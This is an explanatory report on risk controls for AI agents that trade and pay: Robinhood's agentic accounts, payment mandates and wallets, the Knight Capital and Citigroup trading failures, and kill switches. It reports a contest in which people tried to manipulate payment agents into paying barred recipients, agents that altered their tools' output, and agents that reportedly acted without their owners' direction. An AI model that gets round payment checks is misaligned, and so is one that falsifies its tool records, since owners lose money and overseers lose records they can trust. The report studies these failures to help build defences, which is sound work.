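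On 29 September Robinhood announced agents that run inside its app and need no technical set-up. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the customer chose from two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, then typed instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock." Roberts reports that all customers would get access that week, but Robinhood (2026) promised the service "soon" to eligible US customers.

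A connected outside agent can trade only in the dedicated account, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the account numbers, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A prompt injection could therefore expose a customer's savings records even if the agent has only $100 to trade with.

Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time, which reduces the damage from a single mistaken order but doesn't stop the agent from repeating a bad trade. Requiring the customer to approve each trade is a stronger control. This setting is on by default for the in-app agents, though customers can turn it off. Robinhood was still introducing it for outside agents when Finder, a comparison site, reviewed the service.

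When trades don't need approval, the customer relies on a live activity feed and on phone notifications, which arrive after the agent has traded. A sleeping customer won't react to either, and Robinhood plans a feature called Loops that would let an agent follow a strategy overnight. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the agent with their own money before its release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as once a minute. An agent could therefore run up to 480 times in eight hours, and each run could place several trades.

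Customers can disconnect an agent with one tap. Under the employees' agreement, switching off the agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. If the same applies to customers, disconnecting an agent does less than a kill switch, which also cancels open orders.

An agentic account can also be a margin account, in which the customer borrows from the broker. Robinhood warned its employee testers that they could lose more than they had invested by trading on margin. According to Finder, agents cannot yet trade futures or place options orders that combine several contracts. But Robinhood says it intends to add futures for agents, and it is introducing more leverage across its platform. 卜's article *睡着觉也能炒股？*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports leverage of up to ten times on bitcoin and ether contracts and up to four times for intraday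 trading. If agents gain access to these products, more owners could lose more than they deposited.

By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of these uses cannot be trades, although Roberts describes them as agents "transacting". Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools in the first version, and only one places an order. The others do things such as look up a price or check the portfolio. Finder gives a later count of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading in total, or about $8,000 per customer. Even if all that trading had happened on one day, 30 million trades would average only about $53 each.

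### Who is responsible for the losses

Robinhood states in its terms that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders. According to Roberts, the company considers hosting an agent different from giving financial advice, and compares the agent's suggestions to those from a friend or the internet.

The comparison to a friend is imperfect because a friend doesn't place the order, and it fits an outside agent better than one inside the app. For the in-app service, Robinhood chooses which models to offer and supplies the tools that connect them to the market. It also called the agent a "first-party experience" in the employees' agreement.

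The same agreement made testers responsible for any market manipulation by their agents, whether or not they intended it. One example is spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders with a plan to cancel them. A fine for this would be a liability beyond the money in the account.

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent 13 questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers, and asked for answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions and order sizes, and whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on prompt injections or social media rumours. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties, and when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser. Robinhood announced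 its in-app agents three months after the letter, so the questions about brokers' duties concern third-party agents.

Some competitors set tighter limits. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built its service around strict limits on trade size and spending, and that the broker Public requires customers to approve an agent before it starts.

### Many capped accounts in one market

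Foster and Sherman also asked about herding. Agents that are trained on similar data or respond similarly to the same signals may all buy or sell at once. A cap on each account does not prevent this. If 200,000 accounts held $1,000 each, no customer with a cash account could lose more than $1,000 on trades, but the agents together could try to sell $200 million of shares within minutes. With tenfold leverage, the same deposits would support positions of $2 billion. Forced liquidations could then make a fall worse, because each sale pushes the price closer to the level at which the exchange liquidates the next account.

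Alpha Arena offers some evidence that agents running on the same model would lean the same way. Nof1 found habits that persisted from run to run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so much more often. The biases of different models might therefore partly cancel out, but an organiser can't count on this, because Nof1 also found that the similarity between different models' results changed from one run to the next. Robinhood's pricing may also reduce the variety of models in use, because it offers GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 and charges for the other models.

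Customers' own instructions should make their agents less alike. Investors also already herd without AI, as when they rushed into shares of the video game retailer GameStop in 2021. Agents have traded $1.6 billion in total so far, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars of US shares traded every day.

The danger is greater for small companies. One of Robinhood's sample instructions asks the agent to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". If 2,000 customers used it and their agents each put $500 into the same company, they would buy $1 million of its shares, doubling the volume of a stock that normally trades $1 million a day. Scheduled instructions could concentrate the orders further, since Robinhood's example of a Loop is an agent that checks the market every morning.

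Neither Nof1 nor the Hong Kong researchers measured how similarly two accounts trade when they share a model but have different owners and instructions. Robinhood could measure this from its own records. It could also limit the total that agents buy or sell in any one stock, and spread scheduled orders over time. An exchange's circuit breaker would act only after prices had moved sharply.

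## Payment permissions for AI agents, and how they fare under attack

A broker can confine a trading agent to one account and a few kinds of trade, but an agent that shops or pays bills may deal with thousands of sellers. Its owner has to decide whom it may pay, how much and for what. Payment permissions turn those decisions into rules that software can check.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy size 39 running shoes for no more than $120, from either of two shops, by Friday. A permission system first records these terms as a mandate. She signs it with a cryptographic key on her phone, so anyone can check later that she approved the terms and that nobody has changed them.

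The agent then receives a limited credential instead of her card number or bank password. It might be a single-use card number that works only at those two shops, for up to $120, until Friday. If a thief steals it, she loses at most $120, whereas her bank password would expose every account she can reach online.

When the agent tries to pay, software outside the model checks the shop, amount and date against the credential's limits and refuses the payment if any falls outside them. An outsider who manipulates the model can still get only what the rules allow.

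The system also keeps a record in case of a dispute. If the wrong shoes arrive, the shopper needs to show what she approved and what the agent did. The agent's own account is weak evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their tools returned.

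Hua and colleagues built a logging system that records every tool call and approval outside the agent. The system signs the log after each entry and sends the signature to the user, so later tampering can be detected. Each approval covers one exact action, so permission to send Alice a particular email does not cover another recipient or a changed message.

In tests on three benchmarks, these records revealed a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The software missed many of the others because the user's permission existed only in ordinary conversation, which it could not check. When the researchers had the agents record approvals and sensitive actions as structured data, detection rose to 79.8%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 7%. The system relies on the company that runs the agent to install the logging properly.

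Even with a good record, the shopper can get her money back only if someone can reverse the payment or has to compensate her. Card networks have procedures for disputed charges, but most cryptocurrency transfers are final unless a third party holds the money until delivery.

### Mandates, cards and wallets

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, focuses on the mandate. If the shopper is present, the shop draws up a cart with the exact items and price, and she signs it. If she will be away, she signs her conditions in advance and the agent judges whether an offer meets them. The card network and the bank receive a separate mandate showing that an agent is involved and whether the shopper was present. A signed cart is much better evidence of what she wanted than conditions that the agent had to interpret.

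Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both from April 2025, replace the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to an agent that the network recognises. The customer can restrict or cancel the token without replacing the card. Visa's scheme also passes the customer's instructions to the network, which can compare them with the payment request.

A single-use virtual card is a simpler option. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), the payment company Stripe uses these cards to get agents' purchases through, but merchants object that they count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. A single-use card will decline a subscription's second monthly charge but won't cancel the subscription, so the owner may still owe the money.

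A prepaid wallet can combine a balance with a maximum number of payments and an expiry date. The number of payments, n, then takes the place of the rate limit and the reaction time in the loss formula:

direct loss ≤ the smaller of B and (p × n)

If a wallet holds $200 and allows three payments of up to $40 each, the owner can lose at most $120, even if nobody checks the wallet all week. The expiry date doesn't lower this maximum, but it ends the risk from a wallet the owner has forgotten.

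Limiting the number of payments also prevents some mistakes that a spending cap doesn't. A single-use credential would have blocked the second payments for the same data in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, unless the agent could issue itself another credential.

Cryptocurrency wallets can enforce similar rules in code. The owner puts the money in a wallet controlled by a program on the blockchain, and the program rejects any transfer to an unapproved address or above a set amount. This suits agents that make many tiny purchases. Gong describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets agents pay for data and other digital services over ordinary web connections. A person could hardly approve each of these payments, so the program has to check most of them.

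| Design | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, signed cart | The exact items and price | The shopper signs without reading |
| AP2, conditions signed in advance | Price, deadline and other written terms | The agent misjudges whether an offer meets them |
| Visa or Mastercard agent token | Which agent can pay, within the customer's limits | The agent buys the wrong thing |
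| Single-use virtual card | One payment, up to a set amount | The purchase creates a debt that the card doesn't cover |
| Prepaid wallet | Total, number of payments and expiry | The whole allowance goes to a fraudster |
| Wallet rules in code | Payees, amounts and types of transaction | A harmful payment satisfies the rules |

### Within the cap but not authorised

Suppose the agent spends $119 on size 45 shoes at one of the two approved shops on Thursday. The payment goes through because the shop, amount and date all match the permission, even though the shopper never authorised it. It would also go through if the agent bought a $119 gift card and sent the code to a stranger.

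A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Panellists discussed how banks could deal with this at the November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks.

Lowering the cap reduces the loss from a wrong purchase but does not stop the agent from making one. A list of approved payees blocks payments to anyone else, but not to an approved shop that sells the wrong item. Software could catch the wrong size if the mandate specified it and the shop sent an itemised cart with the payment request, but it would not help with an instruction such as "find me something comfortable". Hua and colleagues make this distinction between objective rules, such as a ban on paying one numbered account, and subjective ones, such as a ban on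 paying people the user dislikes, and their system handles only objective rules.

The gap widens when an agent delegates. Gong notes that an agent may depend on a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, each with its own software. Each could stay within its permissions while the final purchase still differed from the original request. He therefore argues that every economically important step has to stay within the mandate, and that checking whether an account was authorised is not enough.

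Asking the user to approve each purchase catches most of the mistakes that payment permissions miss, because she can see, for example, that the shoes are the wrong size. This is easy when the agent buys three things a week, but with hundreds of payments a day she would probably start approving them without looking. She could instead approve only new payees and unusually large payments, and accept that a few small purchases will be wrong.

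### The banks' blocks

In one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab was blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised services read balances.

The immediate problem was customers giving agents their passwords. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on the bank's 13 October earnings call, chief executive Jamie Dimon said "You don't want rogue agents" and the finance chief called the services that share customers' logins insecure. An agent with a password can do anything the customer can, and the bank receives no mandate or cap to check its payments against.

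Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that banks had found outside agents inside customers' accounts and that some appeared to act independently of the customers' instructions. The evidence is thin. It comes from unnamed sources, Reuters could not immediately verify it, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But Mills also reports that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed what an agent did, so it is hard for them to know how often agents act without the customer's direction. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reports that two industry leaders had already warned in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

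Bank of America restricts AI agents' access to accounts and says it will do so until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It also says a person should approve money leaving an account. Citi bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, but lets customers share data with some providers. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes both policies. The banks differ more over cards. JPMorgan blocks agents that shop with a customer's card number, whereas agents already use cards from Bank of America, Citi and Capital One.

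JPMorgan executives said that customers could be liable if an agent with their login did something unwanted. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports similar warnings from other major US banks. Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic transfers, generally does not treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave whoever made it the means of access and had not told the bank to stop. Regulators wrote that rule with people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a bank card. Lawyers expect agents' transactions to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. By early December regulators were reportedly examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair (PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026)).

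Critics can point out that the blocks also protect the banks' profits. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could move idle cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, that would earn the customer $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, nearly half of the three banks' combined earnings. JPMorgan is also building its own tool for moving customers' spare cash, so it objects more to outside agents than to automation itself. The economist also sees a wider risk, because banks use these cheap deposits to fund lending.

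Another objection to a complete ban is that it could make customers less safe, because some will keep sharing passwords or move their money to firms with weaker checks. In *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026), TechRadar hopes that the banks will stop short of a full ban. They could offer a separate account holding, say, $200, with a credential that works only for that account, much as Robinhood does for shares.

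Banks have good reason to block shared passwords but much less reason to refuse an agent a small, separate account, because the balance would cap the direct loss and the bank would know that an agent was using it. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer form of access. Until banks provide one, the organiser of a trial would do better to open a dedicated account with a provider that accepts agents. Letting the agent use a personal login would break most banks' rules and might leave the organiser to bear any loss.

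### The APort Vault contest

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a public contest, held between March and August 2026, that tested whether an AI agent's payment permissions hold under attack. Contestants chatted with an agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it pay someone its policy did not allow. Of the $6,500 in prize money, $5,000 was for the hardest level, and nobody won it. The contest yielded 4,371 usable attack attempts from 1,128 sessions.

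Uchibeke then replayed the attempts on 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one set-up, any transfer the model requested went through if the simulated bank accepted the amount. In the other, a fixed program first checked each transfer against the agent's permissions, including its approved recipients and payment limits. The program did not use the conversation as input, so nothing a contestant told the model could change the program's decision. In earlier tests, this check had taken a median of 53 milliseconds.

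The three middle levels gave the most informative results. At these levels, the agent could pay either one or three approved recipients, and the cap on each payment ranged from $500 to $2,500.

| Result at the three middle levels | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replays | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Model requested a payment | 28,543 (37.1%) | 25,527 (36.8%) |
| A payment went through | 28,521 (37.1%) | 25,370 (36.6%) |
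| A payment reached a barred recipient | 140 (0.18%) | 0 |

The check allowed 25,453 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested and refused 187, including 148 to barred recipients. The totals with and without the check differ because some models had not completed every replay with it in place. In the 68,970 replays that matched exactly, the models made 105 payments to barred recipients without the check and none with it.

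The 0.18% failure rate understates the risk because it averages over many useless attempts, while a fraudster who finds something that works can keep using it. The 140 failures came from 24 of 790 contest sessions, and a single session produced 67 of them. Without the check, about 3% of sessions contained an attempt that beat at least one model. With the check, none did, but the true rate may not be zero, and Uchibeke puts its upper bound at 0.38% of sessions.

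Choosing a better model would have helped less reliably. Five of the 14 models never paid a barred recipient at these levels. But no attempt worked on more than five models, so an attempt that worked on one mostly failed on the others. Switching models could therefore stop a known attack but leave the owner open to a different one.

At the easiest level, where the agent could pay anyone up to $50,000, the check allowed 1,912 of 1,928 transfers. It enforced its permissions, which were very loose. Payments could also be permitted without being authorised at the strictest of the three middle levels, where 809 of 1,293 attempts led all 14 models to pay the approved recipient. Uchibeke did not judge whether any of these payments had a legitimate purpose. The check would allow payments to an approved supplier even if that supplier were dishonest.

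At the hardest level, the agent had no permission to pay anyone, but it was told to try anyway and that a guard would intercept the payment. Without the check, money moved in 5,362 of 22,320 replays. With it, the models made 9,385 attempts in 4,960 replays, all of which failed. The models often tried again after a refusal, so a check that let through even a small share of repeated requests would eventually allow an unauthorized payment.

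The study also tested whether other models could spot the barred payments afterwards. Of those in the fixed record of transfers, Grok 4.6 found 99.1%, while Mistral Medium 3.5 found only 64.4%.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, which is a reason for caution, although others can recompute the main results from the published data. No real money moved, and the agent had only one payment tool. The contestants wrote their attempts against the contest's own agent and could not adapt them to each of the 14 models, so criminals with more at stake might do better. The replays also included no ordinary customers, so they do not measure how often the check would block a legitimate payment. At the strictest middle level, the program required a code that the company's published version does not enforce.

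### A check that covers the final result

A check made before a payment can be out of date by the time the payment happens, for example if cryptocurrency prices or a token's fees change in between. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) built a guard that simulates each transaction, calculates how much the wallet should gain or lose, and proves that any result within certain bounds would satisfy the owner's policy. The wallet then carries out the transaction and cancels all of it if the result falls outside those bounds.

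On a test blockchain, the guard blocked 131 of 140 harmful transactions or series of transactions and allowed 117 of 120 harmless ones. A fixed list of approved addresses and actions blocked 100 of the harmful ones and allowed 100 of the harmless ones. Simulation without the final check missed all 50 cases in which conditions changed after the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a reviewer on a smaller set, blocked 58% of the attacks, compared with 93% for the guard.

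All nine of the guard's failures involved a series of trades that each lost about 1.8%, below the policy's 3% limit. Only the budget of $5,000 per session limited the damage, to between $4,530 and $4,760. Without a guard, losses ranged from $5,700 to $10,800. Because the budget resets each session, an attacker could have taken nearly as much again in the next one. A limit on total losses across all sessions would prevent that.

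The budget also counted ordinary fees, so it refused some honest users' transactions. In a separate test, it refused nine of 200 harmless transactions over five sessions. Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks and used simplified markets, so the 94% prevention rate is not a forecast for real markets.

### Two losses and the limits that would have held

Real agents have lost large sums because they lacked much simpler rules. In one case, about $150,000 in cryptocurrency went to an outsider through Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on request. A list of approved payees would have blocked the transfer, because the outsider would not have been on it. A cap of $100 per payment would have helped only alongside a daily limit or a maximum number of payments, because 1,500 payments of $100 would have added up to the same amount.

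A payee list would have suited Lobstar Wilde less well, because that agent was meant to be able to pay strangers. Its owner needed a cap instead. The agent gave away its entire holding of a token while trying to make a small donation. Based on the OECD's and Sikder's valuations of the loss, the intended donation was worth between $250 and $441, and the agent sent a thousand times that amount. A cap of $500 per payment would have allowed the donation and blocked the transfer that emptied the wallet, provided the agent could not raise the cap itself.

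The two valuations also show a problem with setting that cap in dollars. If the price of a thinly traded token is uncertain by a factor of nearly two, the number of tokens a $500 cap allows is uncertain by the same factor. The owner could avoid this by also capping the number of tokens.

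## Knight Capital and Citigroup: order checks and kill switches

Stockbrokers were checking orders automatically long before anyone let AI agents handle money. Regulators have investigated two expensive failures of those checks in detail, at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup's London trading arm in 2022. Neither involved AI, but in both cases software traded faster than the people watching it could understand.

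### Forty-five minutes at Knight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, the trouble began when the firm added new code to SMARS in late July 2012.

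The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 its developers moved the part of the program that counted the shares Power Peg had bought or sold and signalled it to stop, and they did not retest Power Peg. When Knight installed the new code on the eight SMARS servers, a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the missed server.

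On 1 August, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails about an error in SMARS, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending child orders. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg then started on those as well.

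In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other shares, and lost more than $460 million on them. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got much worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

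Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The actual saving would probably have been larger, because the failed repair later made the problem worse and a small unwanted position is easier to sell without moving the price.

A limit on the size of each order would have done almost nothing to reduce Knight's loss, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. In the loss formula for payments, p (the size of each trade) was small, but r (the rate) was nearly 1,500 trades a second.

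### The Market Access Rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. It covers every broker that can send orders straight to an exchange, whether it trades for customers or with its own money.

Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must check it against a credit threshold for the customer or, if the broker is trading for itself, a capital threshold for the firm. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong. The size check must apply to orders over short periods as well as to each order, which matters when a fault produces thousands of small orders.

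Suppose a customer has a threshold of $1,000, already holds $900 of shares and has no other orders open. An order for $100 can go through. If the customer then sends four more orders for $100 before the first is complete, a check that looks only at the $900 holding would accept those too, and the customer could end up with $1,400. The check therefore has to add up three amounts:

holdings + open orders + new order ≤ threshold

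The broker chooses the threshold. SEC staff say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker should be able to show why it picked its figure and how the figure limits its exposure. They also say that the checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to carry out the trade.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires these checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A broker may buy the software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker may adjust the financial limits during the day, so a customer who wants to trade more has to ask the broker. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a limit that neither the agent nor anyone who has taken control of it can raise.

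The rule applies to computer-generated orders, so it already covers an agent's share orders, but it leaves out futures contracts. Its thresholds protect the broker and the market, and may be far too high to protect the agent's owner. If a retail broker sends its orders through a second broker, the second broker's threshold can apply to the combined orders of all the retail broker's customers. Someone who wants to risk only $1,000 in a trial still needs a prefunded balance or a limit on that one account.

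### Why the rule did not protect Knight

Most of Knight's checks examined orders before they reached SMARS, and they had no reason to reject the 212 customer orders, which were genuine. The error arose inside SMARS, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. One limit did apply to child orders and kept their prices within 9.5% of the market. But it exempted orders that arrived before the opening for the exchange's opening auction, as these 212 had.

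Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares piled up. At the average pace that morning, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute, so they would have passed the limit in about a second. The limit didn't stop the trading because Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders. *Bounded Loops* describes the same defect in an agent's spending limit.

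A hard stop at $2 million might sometimes have interrupted ordinary business, because the account held leftover positions from several sources. But an automatic stop at $50 million would still have halted SMARS after about 20 seconds.

Knight Capital relied on people to watch its positions on a screen. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the account limits, so staff had to remember them. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. They also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

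One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, so the firm had the technology for such a control. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

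The firm's compliance reviews mainly listed its existing controls and did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires, but because of a drafting error it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the agency brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the firm's trading losses.

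### The European kill function

The US rule concentrates on stopping bad orders before they enter the market. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires similar checks and also requires firms to have a way to stop trading that has gone wrong. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a set of technical standards known as RTS 6. Britain kept these standards after leaving the EU.

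*Article 12 Kill functionality* requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff could not do this when they needed to. If several AI agents all traded through one login, their owner would have the same problem and could not stop the faulty agent without stopping the rest.

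A kill switch that only cancelled open orders would not have been enough at Knight, because SMARS continuously sent new orders and many of them became trades. The switch has to block new orders first and then cancel the open ones. RTS 6 deals with runaway software partly through a separate pre-trade check that limits how many times an algorithm may repeat the same strategy before a person has to restart it.

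The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a kill function as well. They must cancel a member's orders on request if the member's own systems cannot, and act when the order book contains erroneous duplicates. This helps when the broken software is also the software that would send the cancellation. The organiser of a trial could similarly find out beforehand how to cancel an agent's orders directly with the broker.

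### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset some of the risk from a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

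A data fault then hid the mistake. The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value, but the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked to override them. A second window showed the total, by now about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to give the final confirmation.

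| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked outright on the order screen | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

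Citigroup avoided a much larger loss because the selling algorithm was designed to spread orders over the day. It released the shares in small pieces and sold $1.4 billion of them in just under 14 minutes, which was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of continental European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and its two British regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

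None of the teams that were supposed to watch for such errors caught this one. The team that normally monitored the desk's orders was on leave, and its replacement did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. As the market fell, it phoned other desks and searched the news for the cause. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, adds that a second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

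The trader found the mistake at 9:07, after noticing that the desk's position was far from what it should have been. Cancelling the order took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10:30. At the average pace, Citigroup sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, which stop an order and which the trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader can dismiss. The window mixed both kinds in one list, with a single button to override all the soft ones.

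The hard blocks worked as designed, but their limits were too high. They applied to each stock separately and cancelled an order only if it exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the trader's intended basket was worth about $166,000, so the dollar limit was roughly 12,000 times as large. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The London desk had only a soft block, set at $100 million, and on the day it could not calculate the total because of the missing price data. It displayed a message saying so and let the trader continue, whereas a check that cannot get the data it needs should refuse the order.

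The FCA concluded that a hard block on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one within two weeks, set at $4 billion, the same as in New York. This would stop a $444 billion basket, but it would not by itself stop one of $1.4 billion, the value of the sales that coincided with the market's fall. Citigroup made other changes that would help stop these smaller mistakes. It cut the limit per stock to $250 million and blocked any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading. It also tightened a control that suspends selling when a stock's price moves too far, lowering the threshold from 15% to its old setting of 5%. The bank had raised it in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

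The organiser of a small trial can set much tighter limits than a bank, whose traders sometimes have good reason to place very large orders. If an agent's normal trade is $20, a hard block at $50 allows some variation and still stops a $200 order caused by an extra zero.

Soft blocks are of doubtful use with AI agents. The trader dismissed the 711 warnings without reading them. An agent would read them all in seconds, but it might decide that they did not matter. In Uchibeke's payment contest, models often tried again after the check refused a transfer. A soft block makes more sense if the warning goes to a person and the order waits for an answer.

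In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says that a limit does not count as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it. Traders must also not be able to get round it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step, such as retyping the order. That might well have exposed the error at Citigroup, where a single click was enough to get past the block.

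### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch does not reverse completed trades, so Knight still held long and short positions worth about $6.65 billion in total when it stopped SMARS. Its final loss depended on the prices at which it could close them. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, most of them by mistake, before it cancelled its order.

Stopping can also leave a trader with half of a transaction, as happened to Citigroup in May 2018, according to the PRA. To move a client's holding from another bank, Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same closing price, so that the two trades cancelled out. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff split the purchase into smaller orders and resubmitted 2 million shares in time, but nobody noticed that the exchange had also rejected the sale. Citigroup's buying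 pushed up the price it paid. Without the matching sale, the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

An agent that hedges, using one position to protect another, could get into the same situation. Suppose it buys $10,000 of shares in one airline and places an order to sell short $10,000 of another, expecting the first to do better. The owner presses the kill switch after the purchase but before the short sale. If a rise in fuel prices then lowers both share prices by 8%, the owner loses $800. Had the short sale gone through, its gain would have cancelled the loss.

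A switch that cancels every open order may also cancel the ones that limit losses. In the Alpha Arena trade described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had planned to close its bitcoin position at a loss of about $1,030 if the price fell. If that exit was an order waiting at the exchange, a kill switch would have canceled it and left the position open. The loss could then have grown to about $2,500 before the exchange forced a liquidation. The owner of a trading agent should decide in advance which orders the switch keeps and who closes the remaining positions.

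Knight's and Citigroup's positions were large enough to move prices, so closing them all at once would have added to the loss. This matters little for a $1,000 account of widely traded shares. The owner can sell within seconds, and a 5% fall before the sale would cost $50.

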